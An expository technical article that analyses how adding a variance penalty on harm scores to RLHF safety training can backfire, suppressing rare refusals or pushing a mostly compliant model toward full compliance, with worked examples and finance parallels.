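# What variance penalties on harm scores do to a language model's learned behavior

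## What a variance penalty on harm scores is and why one might add it

A variance penalty on harm scores is a term that a developer can add to a language model's training objective to prevent rare replies that are much more harmful than the rest. Training against harm usually means scoring each reply for harm and lowering the average score. The penalty also lowers the variance, a measure of how far the scores spread around their average. But an unusually safe reply increases the variance just as an unusually harmful one does, so the penalty can also discourage rare refusals.

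### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. The model is therefore a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule a policy.

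The standard way to change the policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages. First, the model learns to imitate example replies. Next, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred reply the higher score. This usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of one point means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of three points means about 95%. In the last stage, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring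 replies more probable.

The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard starts to produce bad text. Developers therefore subtract a second quantity, and the objective becomes

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y a reply, r the reward, E the average over prompts and sampled replies, and π the policy being trained. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over replies that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its starting point.

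Many recent systems use a group-based version of the last stage, the best known being GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*). Each reply is therefore judged only relative to the others in its group. The groups also make a variance penalty easy to try, because each prompt already has several scored replies.

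### Safe RLHF and the offsetting problem

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores them separately. Annotators marked each reply as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels trained a separate "cost model", which outputs a harm score. Higher scores mean more harmful replies, and zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe.

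Dai and colleagues wanted a policy that maximizes reward while keeping the harm score of every reply at zero or below. Reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee that for all possible replies, so they constrained the average instead. In its simplest form, the constraint is E[C] ≤ 0, where C is the harm score. During training, a weight on harm, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average is over the limit and falls once it is under. Over three rounds, the share of replies to the evaluation prompts that human annotators labeled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Constraining average harm is still a common starting point, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

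A model can meet a constraint on its average harm score and still give some harmful replies. Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of three ways, each a third of the time, with harm scores of −6, −6 and +9. The two very safe replies offset the harmful one, so the average is −1 and the model meets the constraint, even though one reply in three is well over the limit. A model whose three replies all score −1 has the same average but never exceeds the limit.

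Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and found it in trained models. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average harm score was already under the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training on the average constraint did not make the model safer because it already met the constraint. They also scored models trained with Safe RLHF. One built on Alpaca-7B had an average harm score of −12.5, but more than 9% of its replies scored above zero. Another, built on Llama3.2-3B, averaged −6.9, with 23% above zero. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to expected-harm constraints in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

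The problem is worse if the harmful replies are rare, because then testing tends to miss them too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that safety evaluations search for the prompts that cause harm and disregard the range of replies a model can give to any one prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested that range by putting 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, changing the random seed and the temperature (which sets how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Some of this is noise in the hardware or the judge, since 5% to 12% of requests changed label even at temperature zero, where sampling should not be random. Much of the instability also came from requests for copyrighted text, where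 it is unclear how harmful compliance is. Still, Larsen concludes that safety training could benefit from explicitly penalizing inconsistent refusals, which is close to proposing a penalty on spread.

### The mean-variance objective

The simplest such penalty replaces the average harm with

E[C] + λ · Var(C), to be minimized.

E[C] is the average harm score. Var(C) is the variance, E[(C − E[C])²], which is the average squared distance of the scores from E[C]. The penalty weight λ is zero or larger and sets how much variance counts relative to average harm. Papers on Safe RLHF often use λ for the Lagrange multiplier, which instead weighs harm against helpfulness. In training, the expression would be used alongside the reward and the KL penalty.

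With λ = 0.1, the objective assigns different values to the two policies, which have the same average. The third row is a mirror image of the first.

| Harm scores, equally likely | Average | Variance | E[C] + 0.1 · Var(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, −6, +9 | −1 | 50 | 4 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −11, +4, +4 | −1 | 50 | 4 |

The model in the third row usually gives a mildly harmful answer and occasionally a firm refusal. The penalty treats that refusal exactly like the dangerous reply in the first row.

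λ has a unit. If harm comes in points, variance comes in points squared, and the two can only be added if λ is in "per point". This has practical consequences, because the size of a point is largely an accident of how the cost model was built. Multiply every score in the table by ten and nothing about the replies has changed, but the first row's average becomes −10 and its variance 5,000, and λ has to shrink to 0.01 to keep the same balance. Even within Safe RLHF the scale need not stay fixed: from the second round on, Dai and colleagues added a term to the cost model's training that pulls all scores toward zero. A value of λ that suits one cost model therefore says little about what would suit another.

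A similar objective has already been used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) requires the average harm score plus K times the standard deviation to stay under a limit. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in points, like the scores, and K needs no unit. The added term is meant to give statistical confidence that the true average is under the limit, so K shrinks as the number of samples grows. A developer who dislikes spread for its own sake would keep the weight fixed regardless of the amount of data.

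Safe replies can offset harmful ones in an average score, which is a reason to look beyond the average, but variance is not the only alternative. Peng and colleagues count only the part of each score above zero so that safe replies cannot offset harmful ones. Chaudhary and colleagues minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm over a specified worst fraction of replies. Unlike these measures, variance also depends on the scores of the safest replies.

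### What the variance is taken over

"The variance of the harm score" is ambiguous unless one specifies what varies and what stays fixed. There are at least five possibilities, and penalizing one can have quite different effects from penalizing another.

The most direct kind of variance to penalize is the variance over sampled replies to one prompt, which is the kind of inconsistency Larsen measured. A second is the variance over prompts, or over wordings of the same request. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared system prompts that encouraged tool use, stayed neutral or stressed safety. Across these prompts, the rate at which models used tools safely varied by 21 percentage points for the steadiest of six models and by 57 for the least steady. Wang and colleagues study a penalty on this second kind, the average risk plus λ times the variance of the per-context averages. They show that an optimizer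 can lower the penalty either by improving the model's behavior in the worse context or by degrading it in the better one. To prevent the degradation, they hold the trusted context's score fixed as a target and move only the others toward it.

These two kinds add up to the whole. The law of total variance states that

Var(C) = E[Var(C | x)] + Var(E[C | x]).

The total variance of harm scores is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance among replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and the second is the variance of the prompts' average scores. For example, a dangerous request might come in two equally common wordings. When asked plainly, the model gives replies scoring −8 or −6 with equal probability. When the request is wrapped in a role-play, the replies score −4 or +2, also with equal probability. The variances within the wordings are 1 and 9, which average to 5. The average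 scores are −7 and −1, which have a variance of 9. The total is 14, the same as the variance of the four scores computed directly. A penalty computed inside GRPO's groups would act on the within-prompt variance of 5, the one Wang and colleagues analyze on the between-prompt variance of 9, and a pooled estimate, such as the one in the high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues, on all 14.

Variation in harm scores within a prompt can also be useful, because it lets training reduce average harm. The same first term appears in the 2026 paper by Chittepu and colleagues on Lagrangian reward augmentation. For the best policy under the KL penalty, average harm falls as the Lagrange multiplier rises, at a rate equal to that within-prompt variance divided by β. If all replies to a prompt have the same harm score, penalizing average harm can't shift the policy toward less harmful replies to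 that prompt.

A penalty can also apply to the variance across scoring criteria for a single reply. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) address another form of the offsetting problem, which they call "constraint neglect", where a reply that is excellent on correctness can make up for a failure on safety or formatting. Their method approximately subtracts a multiple of the variance across criteria from the average score. Two replies can each have no variance across criteria and still differ enormously in harm, so this penalty does not directly target rare bad replies.

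Safe RLHF was built only for single-turn exchanges. In a longer conversation, one could penalize the variance in harm scores from turn to turn, or the variance of the conversation's total harm. A conversation that scores 3 on every turn has no turn-to-turn variance, however large its total grows. If C₁ and C₂ are the harm scores of two turns, the variance of their total is Var(C₁) + Var(C₂) + 2 Cov(C₁, C₂). The covariance term lowers this variance if the model tends to become more careful after a harmful first turn, and raises it if the model tends to continue being harmful.

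Finally, several reward models or judges can score the same reply, and their scores will differ. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that 12 versions of a judge's instructions gave one model, DeepSeek V3, harmful-response rates from 13.3% to 37.5%. Averaged over the models tested, most of the variation came from rewording alone. The experiment changed only the instructions, not the judge, but using separately trained reward models raises the same issue. Variance here measures uncertainty about the score, and penalizing it steers training away from replies the scorers disagree about, whether or not the policy itself behaves erratically.

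### Dominance, and the question it raises

Whether lower variance is worth a higher average harm score is often a matter of taste, but not when one policy dominates the other. One policy dominates another if it is no more likely to exceed any given harm score and is less likely to exceed at least one. Equivalently, if each policy's replies are sorted from least to most harmful, the dominating policy's reply is never more harmful than the other's at the same position, and is less harmful at some position. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use it as a training constraint in place of the average, and note that it leaves many pairs of policies unranked. For example, it cannot rank a policy scoring −6, −6, +9 against one scoring −1, −1, −1, because the first is more likely to exceed zero and the second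 is more likely to exceed −3. A developer may well choose the second out of ordinary caution.

Monotonicity is the requirement that a risk measure never rate a dominating policy as riskier. The average meets this requirement, but the mean-variance objective does not. Suppose training leaves the role-play replies at −4 and +2 but worsens the plain ones from −8 and −6 to −2 and 0. The original policy dominates the new one, since no reply has become safer and half have become more harmful. But the two wordings now have the same average, and the total variance drops from 14 to 5. With λ = 1, the original policy scores −4 + 14 = 10 and the new one scores −1 + 5 = 4. Lower scores are better, so the objective ranks the more harmful policy first.

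The comparison covers only harm, and a dominated policy might still be more helpful. Training would not necessarily produce the dominated policy even if the penalized score ranks it higher, because the plain average still favors the other policy and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move. With a small enough λ, the ranking would not have reversed at all. The question is when a variance penalty on harm expresses reasonable caution and when it favors a policy whose harm scores are worse on every count.

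## Which replies the penalty punishes: calculations for a single reply

Policy gradient algorithms such as GRPO assign a number to each sampled reply and make replies with lower numbers more probable. We can therefore find out when a variance penalty works against safety by calculating the number it assigns to a single reply, which follows algebraically from the definition of the objective. How often this happens with real harm scores is an empirical question.

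### The effective cost of a reply

Let m be the average harm score under the current policy and v the variance. The gradient of m, written ∇m, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises m fastest. Policy gradient methods rest on the identity

∇m = E[C · ∇log π],

where ∇log π is the direction that makes the sampled reply more probable. Training steps against the gradient, so the higher a reply's harm score, the harder the step pushes its probability down. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, apply the same identity to the variance. Since Var(C) = E[C²] − m², and the gradient of m² is 2m∇m,

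∇Var(C) = E[C² · ∇log π] − 2m · E[C · ∇log π] = E[(C² − 2mC) · ∇log π].

The probabilities of all replies must sum to one, so E[∇log π] = 0, and adding a constant inside the round brackets changes nothing. Adding m² turns C² − 2mC into (C − m)². The gradient of the whole objective is then

∇(E[C] + λVar(C)) = E[(C + λ(C − m)²) · ∇log π].

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a different harm score. A reply scoring c enters training as if its harm were

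c + λ(c − m)²,

which one can call its effective cost. Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, and Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, use the same expression with the signs reversed, for rewards. Luo and colleagues warn that this kind of modification can turn a good reward into a bad one.

The training algorithm has to estimate m. Luo and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate of the product m∇m requires two separate sets of samples, one for each factor. Group-based training already provides both sets, since the developer can estimate m for each reply from the other replies in its group.

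The effective cost is a parabola in c, with slope 1 + 2λ(c − m). Near the average and above it, the slope is positive, so a less harmful reply has a lower effective cost. At c = m − 1/(2λ) the slope is zero, and below that point lower harm raises the effective cost. With an average of 5 and λ = 0.5, the turning point is 4:

| Harm score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective cost | 12.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |

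In this case a refusal scoring 0 costs as much as a reply scoring 8.

The same limit appears in finance. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers an investor who maximizes the average payoff minus θ/2 times its variance. If one payoff is at least as good as another in every outcome, the investor ranks the two correctly as long as neither ever exceeds its own average by more than 1/θ. For any payoff that exceeds its average by more than this, there is always a slightly better one that the investor ranks lower. If harm is a negative payoff and θ = 2λ, the limit is again 1/(2λ) on the safe side of the average. In one of the paper's examples, the first payoff is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the second is 1, 2, 3 or 5. The average minus the variance is 1.25 for the first and 0.56 for the second,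 so the investor picks the first, although the second is never worse. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) proposed a modified rule that differs from mean-variance only beyond the limit.

The turning point only compares a reply with slightly more or less harmful ones. Whether training makes the reply more or less probable depends on how its effective cost compares with the average effective cost of all replies, which is m + λv. A reply scoring m − d has an effective cost of m − d + λd². This exceeds the average when

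λ(d² − v) > d.

The reply therefore has to be more than one standard deviation below the average, and λ has to be large enough. A rare reply can easily meet the first condition because it can lie far from the average without adding much to v.

With the penalty, training makes some replies more probable even though they are more harmful than average. Solving the inequality shows that a reply becomes more probable if its score is within √(v + 1/(4λ²)) of the turning point. If the variance in the example above is 4, the range is about 1.8 to 6.2. A reply scoring 6 therefore becomes more probable despite being more harmful than average, while replies scoring 0 or 1 become less probable.

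These calculations are exact only if training can adjust the probability of each reply separately. A neural network uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every reply, so making one refusal less likely would probably make similar refusals less likely too.

### A rare refusal

Suppose a model always answers a certain request with a reply that has a harm score of 2. A second model gives the same reply 90% of the time and refuses the other 10% of the time, and a refusal scores 0. The second model dominates the first because its replies are never more harmful and are sometimes less harmful.

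The first model has an average of 2 and no variance, so its objective value is 2 whatever λ is. The second has an average of 1.8 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36, so its objective value is 1.8 + 0.36λ. When λ is above 0.56, the model that never refuses scores better on the objective than the one that sometimes does.

Training adjusts the model reply by reply rather than comparing whole policies, but its steps go wrong at nearly the same λ. With λ = 1 and a refusal rate of 10%, the second model's usual reply has a harm score plus penalty of 2 + 0.2² = 2.04, while its refusal has 0 + 1.8² = 3.24, so each step makes refusals rarer. At this refusal rate, the same happens whenever λ is above 0.625. When λ is between 0.56 and 0.625, the objective ranks never refusing above refusing 10% of the time, yet training that starts at 10% still increases refusals.

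The disagreement goes away if one looks at every refusal rate. With a refusal rate of q, the objective is

2(1 − q) + 4λq(1 − q).

This increases with q while q is below 1/2 − 1/(4λ), and decreases after that. Its lowest possible value for any λ is 0, which the model reaches by refusing every time, so the objective has the right optimum here. But with λ = 1 the peak is at q = 25%, and only a model that already refuses more often than that learns to refuse every time. A model that refuses less often loses the refusals it has.

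### Moderate harm every time

In another simple case, one policy always gives a reply that scores 3. The other gives a reply that scores 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the remaining 10%, for an average of 1 and a variance of 9. Its objective value is 1 + 9λ, which is above 3 once λ exceeds 0.22. A developer who uses a larger λ accepts three times the average harm in return for consistency.

That may or may not be a good trade, but neither policy dominates the other, because the mixed policy is less likely to exceed a score of 1 and more likely to exceed a score of 5. The preference is also easy to justify if the developer thinks that damage grows with the cube of the harm score. Always scoring 3 then does 27 units of damage, while the mixed policy does 100 on average. No such assumption can justify turning down the rare refusals. As long as more harm is worse, replacing some 2s with 0s lowers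 the average damage, however damage depends on the score.

Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, trace the difference to the shape of the quadratic function. Without further assumptions, choosing by mean and variance alone implies that the value of an outcome is a quadratic function of its size, so the value rises up to a point and then falls. They illustrate the problem with two lottery tickets, each with an even chance of winning. Both lose 5 if they don't win, but one pays 25 and the other 45. The means are 10 and 20, and the variances are 225 and 625. Someone who subtracts 0.025 times the variance from the mean values both tickets at 4.375, although the second is obviously better. The insurance theorist Karl Borch took examples of this kind to prove that mean-variance preferences are impossible. Johnstone and Lindley consider that conclusion too strong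 and argue that the examples only rule out being indifferent between *every* pair of gambles with those means and variances.

Even when the penalized objective ranks the uniform policy above the mixed one, training doesn't necessarily lead from the mixed policy to the uniform one. With λ = 0.3, the mixed policy's replies at 0 and 10 have effective costs of 0.3 and 34.3. A new reply scoring 3 would have an effective cost of 4.2, which is above the mixed policy's average of 3.7. Training removes the 10s and keeps the 0s, which is better than either original policy. The trade-off between the two policies arises only if the model can't separate its 0s from its 10s. For example, a full answer might score 0 on most requests and 10 on a few that look the same to the model. An evasive answer that always scores 3 would then avoid the occasional 10.

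Training can also get stuck at a policy whose replies all get the same score. If every reply scores 3, the variance is zero, and the condition for making a safer reply less probable becomes d > 1/λ. A new reply scoring 0 has d = 3, so training makes it less probable when λ is above 1/3. Here the penalty does cause a dominance error, because always scoring 0 is better in every respect than always scoring 3.

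### Yes-or-no harm and the starting policy

Many judges only label a reply as harmful or not. Let a harmful reply score 1 and any other reply 0, and let p be the probability that the model complies with a harmful request. The average is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the objective becomes

J(p) = p + λp(1 − p).

Its slope is 1 + λ(1 − 2p). With λ at 1 or below, the slope is never negative, so reducing p always helps. With λ above 1, the slope is negative whenever

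p > 1/2 + 1/(2λ),

and gradient descent then pushes harm up. At λ = 2 the border is 75%. A model that complies 80% of the time has an objective value of 1.12. Complying every time lowers it to 1, and refusing every time would lower it to 0. Refusing is the global optimum, but the model moves toward 100% compliance, because at p = 0.8 a refusal has an effective cost of 1.28 and a harmful reply only 1.08.

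Below p = 1/2, the variance term helps reduce harmful replies, as the developer intends. At p = 0.1 and λ = 2, the slope is 2.6, compared with 1 for average harm alone, so the penalty speeds up the removal of the remaining harmful replies. The term reinforces whatever the model mostly does, so its effect depends on whether the model already refuses most of the time.

The choice between within-prompt and total variance also matters. Suppose there are ten equally common harmful requests. The model complies with nine of them 10% of the time and with the tenth, perhaps a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training), 80% of the time. If the developer penalizes the variance within each prompt at λ = 2, compliance falls on the nine requests and rises on the tenth. If the developer pools all replies and penalizes the total variance, m is the overall compliance rate of 17%, and the slope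 is proportional to 1 + 2(1 − 0.34) = 2.32 for every request, so compliance falls on the tenth too. Pooling prevents the rise here because the model is mostly safe. If the model were mostly unsafe, pooling could raise compliance even on requests it usually refuses.

Xia derives an exact formula that explains why small steps can miss the better policy. For harm scores, the change in the objective from one policy to another equals the change that the current effective costs predict, minus λ(m′ − m)², where m′ is the new policy's average. In the example, the effective costs predict that moving from 80% compliance to none makes the objective worse by 0.16. The extra term is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, so the objective actually improves by 1.12. The squared term is negligible for a small step, so gradient descent doesn't account for it. A policy can therefore satisfy the usual first-order condition for an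 optimum and still be far from the best one. Xia lists getting trapped at local optima and sensitivity to the starting point among the known weaknesses of gradient methods for this problem.

Other algorithms can get stuck in the same way. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, replace m with a guess, which they call a pseudo mean. Their algorithm finds the best policy for that guess, sets the guess to the new policy's average, and repeats. With λ = 2 and yes-or-no harm, a first guess of 0.8 makes harm plus penalty lower for complying than for refusing. The policy switches to full compliance, the guess becomes 1, and the algorithm stops. A first guess of 0.7 leads to full refusal instead. Xia and Yu prove that their method reaches a local optimum, but they need an extra condition to prove that it reaches the global one.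 In their tests, it found the global optimum for portfolio selection and queueing but only local optima for inventory management.

The pseudo mean also suggests two fixes. A developer could try many guesses between 0 and 1 and keep the best result. A simpler choice is to fix the guess at the score of a refusal and never update it. If no reply scores lower than a refusal, the effective cost then rises with harm over the whole range, so the objective can't rank a dominated policy first. It still weighs very harmful replies more heavily than the plain average does. But it no longer measures variance, since it would penalize a policy that always scores 3 even though that policy's scores don't vary.

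### What a KL penalty changes

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which one might expect to prevent such runaway behavior. Without a variance term, the best policy under a KL penalty has a standard closed form. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) states it for rewards. For harm, it is π ∝ π_ref · exp(−c/β). This formula multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that shrinks as the reply's harm increases, and scales the results to sum to one.

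Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give a more general version, developed for image generators, in which the objective can depend on the whole distribution of outputs. In place of c, the exponent contains the rate at which the objective changes when a given output becomes slightly more probable. For the mean-variance objective, that rate is the effective cost plus a constant, so

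π ∝ π_ref · exp(−[c + λ(c − m)²]/β).

The formula for π depends on m, which is the average harm under π itself. To find the policy, we have to assume a value for m, compute the resulting policy, and check that its average harm equals m. More than one value may pass the check.

Passaro and colleagues' guarantee of a single solution requires a convex objective. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Density Control*, classify the mean minus the variance as non-convex, because mixing policies creates variance. Always refusing and always complying both have zero variance, but tossing a coin between them gives the most variance possible for a yes-or-no score. Variance therefore rises and then falls as the policy moves from one extreme to the other.

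In the yes-or-no example, adding the variance penalty can turn a run that would nearly eliminate compliance into one that makes it nearly universal. Suppose the reference model complies 80% of the time and β = 0.2. With no variance penalty, the best policy complies 2.6% of the time. With λ = 2, three compliance rates satisfy the formula: almost 0%, about 73% and about 99.8%. The middle one is unstable because small moves away from it grow, so training that starts from the reference model's 80% ends at 99.8%. The objective value there, including the KL penalty, is 1.04, compared with 0.32 at the solution near zero (lower is better).

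A stronger KL penalty removes the extra solutions. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible harm scores, there is only one solution whenever λR² ≤ 2β. That solution can still be more harmful than the reference model. With β = 1 and λ = 2 in the same example, the only solution is a compliance rate of 86%, which is higher than the reference model's rate. Without the variance penalty, it would be 60%. In the earlier case with several solutions, a search over all policies would have found the safe one. Here such a search would not help, because the more harmful policy is the optimum of the penalized objective.

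Some objectives that depend on the whole distribution behave differently. Matrenok and colleagues study pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. With yes-or-no rewards and a KL penalty, the equation for the best success rate also has that rate on both sides, but they prove that it has only one solution. The more often a model succeeds, the less another success adds to pass@k, so the incentive to improve weakens. For a model that mostly complies, a variance penalty instead strengthens the incentive to comply as compliance rises, because m rises too, which puts refusals further from the average and increases the effective penalty on them.

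### Adding a helpfulness reward

The examples so far cover only harm, but developers also reward helpfulness. If the objective subtracts the average reward, a reply's effective penalty becomes c + λ(c − m)² − r, where r is the reply's reward. The reward has no squared term because the objective penalizes only the variance of the harm score.

Suppose that in the rare-refusal example an answer earns h points more reward than a refusal. At a refusal rate of 10%, training makes refusals rarer when λ is above (2 − h)/3.2. With h = 1 this threshold is 0.31, half of what it was without the reward. Never refusing also now has an advantage, since it is more helpful. If h were above 2, average harm and reward alone would favor always answering, and the developer would presumably want that. For smaller h, the original problem remains. The reward already accounts for the help a user loses when the model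 refuses, and the variance term penalizes refusals further only because they are rare.

In the moderate-harm example, the reward can instead work against the evasive answers that always score 3. If those answers are one point less helpful, λ has to exceed 0.33 rather than 0.22 before the objective favors them.

With yes-or-no harm, a reward h for complying changes the slope to 1 − h + λ(1 − 2p). This lowers the compliance rate above which training increases harm. At λ = 2, the rate falls from 75% to 62.5% when h = 0.5. When h is above 1, answering is worth more than the harm it does, and the penalty can cause the reverse problem, excessive refusal. For example, at h = 1.5 and λ = 2, answering every time gives the best objective value, but training moves a model that answers less than 37.5% of the time toward refusing every time. This could happen on a borderline request that the judge marks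 as harmful but the developer would rather have the model answer.

If the Lagrange multiplier in Safe RLHF applies to the whole harm objective, including the variance term, the turning point stays at m − 1/(2λ), and a larger multiplier only reduces the reward's relative weight. So when harm exceeds the limit and the multiplier rises, the effective costs influence training more strongly, even when they favor more compliance.

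### Rescaling the harm score

Because λ has a unit, its effect depends on the scale of the harm scores, and Luo and colleagues note that rescaling may change the optimal policy. They also test this sensitivity in experiments. If the developer multiplies every score by a positive number k, the objective becomes

E[kC] + λVar(kC) = k · (E[C] + kλVar(C)).

Multiplying every score by k has the same effect on which policy is best as multiplying λ by k, because the average grows by a factor of k and the variance by k². In the rare-refusal example, λ = 0.1 is well below the 0.56 at which the ranking reverses. If the same replies score 20 and 0 instead of 2 and 0, the ranking reverses at 0.056, and λ = 0.1 is too high. With yes-or-no harm, λ = 0.5 is safe if a harmful reply scores 1. If it scores 10, the same λ acts like 5, and any model that complies more than 60% of the time gets worse. Adding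 a constant to every score doesn't have this effect, because it shifts the average and the turning point equally.

Replacing the variance with K times the standard deviation, as in the high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues, makes the balance independent of the scale of the scores. If s is the standard deviation, the turning point is m − s/K, which scales with the scores. But the yes-or-no case gets worse in one respect, because the standard deviation penalty pushes harm up for any positive K when compliance is high enough, whereas the variance penalty does so only if λ is above 1. With K = 0.5, this happens above about 95% compliance.

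Another way to fix the scale is to standardize the harm scores within each group, as GRPO does with rewards, and apply the penalty to the results. Each reply then has a standardized score z, the number of standard deviations its harm score is above the group average, and a penalized score of z + λz². Suppose one of eight replies is a refusal and the other seven are equally harmful. The refusal has z = −2.65 and the others have z = 0.38. With λ = 0.5, their penalized scores are 0.85 and 0.45, so training makes the refusal less probable. Standardizing removes the size of the harm, so the result is the same whether the other seven replies are slightly or catastrophically worse than the refusal.

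## What finance theory shows about harm that accumulates over several turns

A language model writes the later turns of a conversation with the early ones already in its context. A mean-variance objective on the conversation's total harm can favor one reply when applied at the start and a different one when applied again halfway through. This is an example of time inconsistency, in which the best plan at one moment is no longer the best later. Vigna traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Strotz. The mean-variance case has received most attention in finance, because investors can change their portfolios many times before the date when they measure the result.

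### A two-turn conversation

Suppose harm adds up over two turns. The first turn brings a harm of 0 or 4 with equal probability, perhaps because the request is ambiguous and the model can't tell what the user wants. At the second turn, the model has seen which of the two happened, and its reply adds either 0 or 2. There are four possible plans:

| When the model adds 2 | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Objective |
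|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 4λ |
| Only after a clean first turn | 2 or 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 + λ |
| Only after a harmful first turn | 0 or 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 + 9λ |
| Always | 2 or 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4λ |

Once λ is above 1/3, the second plan has the lowest objective value. It adds harm to conversations that began well, which brings their totals closer to those of conversations that began badly. The first plan dominates it, since harm totals of 0 or 4 are never worse than 2 or 4.

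After a clean first turn, the model can finish with a total harm of 0 or 2, and both outcomes are certain. The same objective is therefore 0 for the first and 2 for the second, so adding no harm is better whatever λ is.

### The term that disappears

The law of total variance, which earlier separated the variance within prompts from the variance between them, also explains this reversal. Let H be what happened in the first turn and C the total harm. Write J₀ for the objective at the start and J₁ for the same objective after the first turn, which is E[C | H] + λVar(C | H). Splitting the variance of C by first turns instead of prompts gives

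J₀ = E[J₁] + λ · Var(E[C | H]).

*Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Czichowsky, 2010) gives the same equation for an investor's wealth. The last term is the variance of the conditional mean, which measures how much the expected total depends on the first turn. If the model never adds harm, the expected totals after the two possible first turns are 0 and 4, with a variance of 4. If it adds 2 after a clean first turn, they are 2 and 4, with a variance of 1. Once the first turn is over, only one of the two expected totals still applies, so the term is zero.

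Czichowsky explains the investor's change of mind in the same way. At the start, the investor plans later trades partly to offset the risk of earlier ones. By the time of the later trades, the earlier results are known and that risk is gone, so the investor picks trades on their own merits.

The extra term also prevents dynamic programming, the usual method for planning over several steps, from working. Dynamic programming finds the best last action for every possible history, then the best second-to-last action given those, and so on back to the start. This works if an improvement after one history is always an improvement overall, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. Average harm meets this condition, but the variance of the conditional mean does not, because it depends on how the histories compare with one another. For example, lowering the total after a clean turn from 2 to 0 improves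 that conversation but increases the variance by moving it further from conversations that started badly.

The slope of the effective cost, 1 + 2λ(c − m), is the weight that the start-of-conversation objective gives to further harm after each first turn. Under the second plan with λ = 1, the average total m is 3. If the harm total is 4 after the first turn, one more point counts as 3 points. If the total is 2, one more point counts as −1, so the objective rewards more harm. When someone re-evaluates after the first turn, an extra point that is sure to occur counts as exactly 1 in both cases.

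Counting harm more heavily after a bad turn may be what a developer wants. Suppose the more harmful second reply is also more helpful, by an amount worth h points. If the model re-evaluates after the first turn, it should give that reply exactly when h is above 2. At the start, the best plan is to give it only after a clean first turn if h is between 2 − 6λ and 2 + 6λ, or between 1 and 3 when λ = 1/6. If h is 2.5, then after a harmful first turn the model withholds a reply it would otherwise give, which is ordinary caution. If h is 1.5, then after a clean first turn the model gives a reply that isn't worth its harm, only to even out the totals.

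### Committing to the initial plan

An investor can deal with the inconsistency through precommitment, which means choosing the best plan at the start and following it regardless. Researchers took a long time to work out how to find that plan because dynamic programming doesn't apply directly. Li and Ng (2000), in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, derived an explicit solution for an investor who trades at several fixed dates, and Zhou and Li (2000), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, did so for continuous trading.

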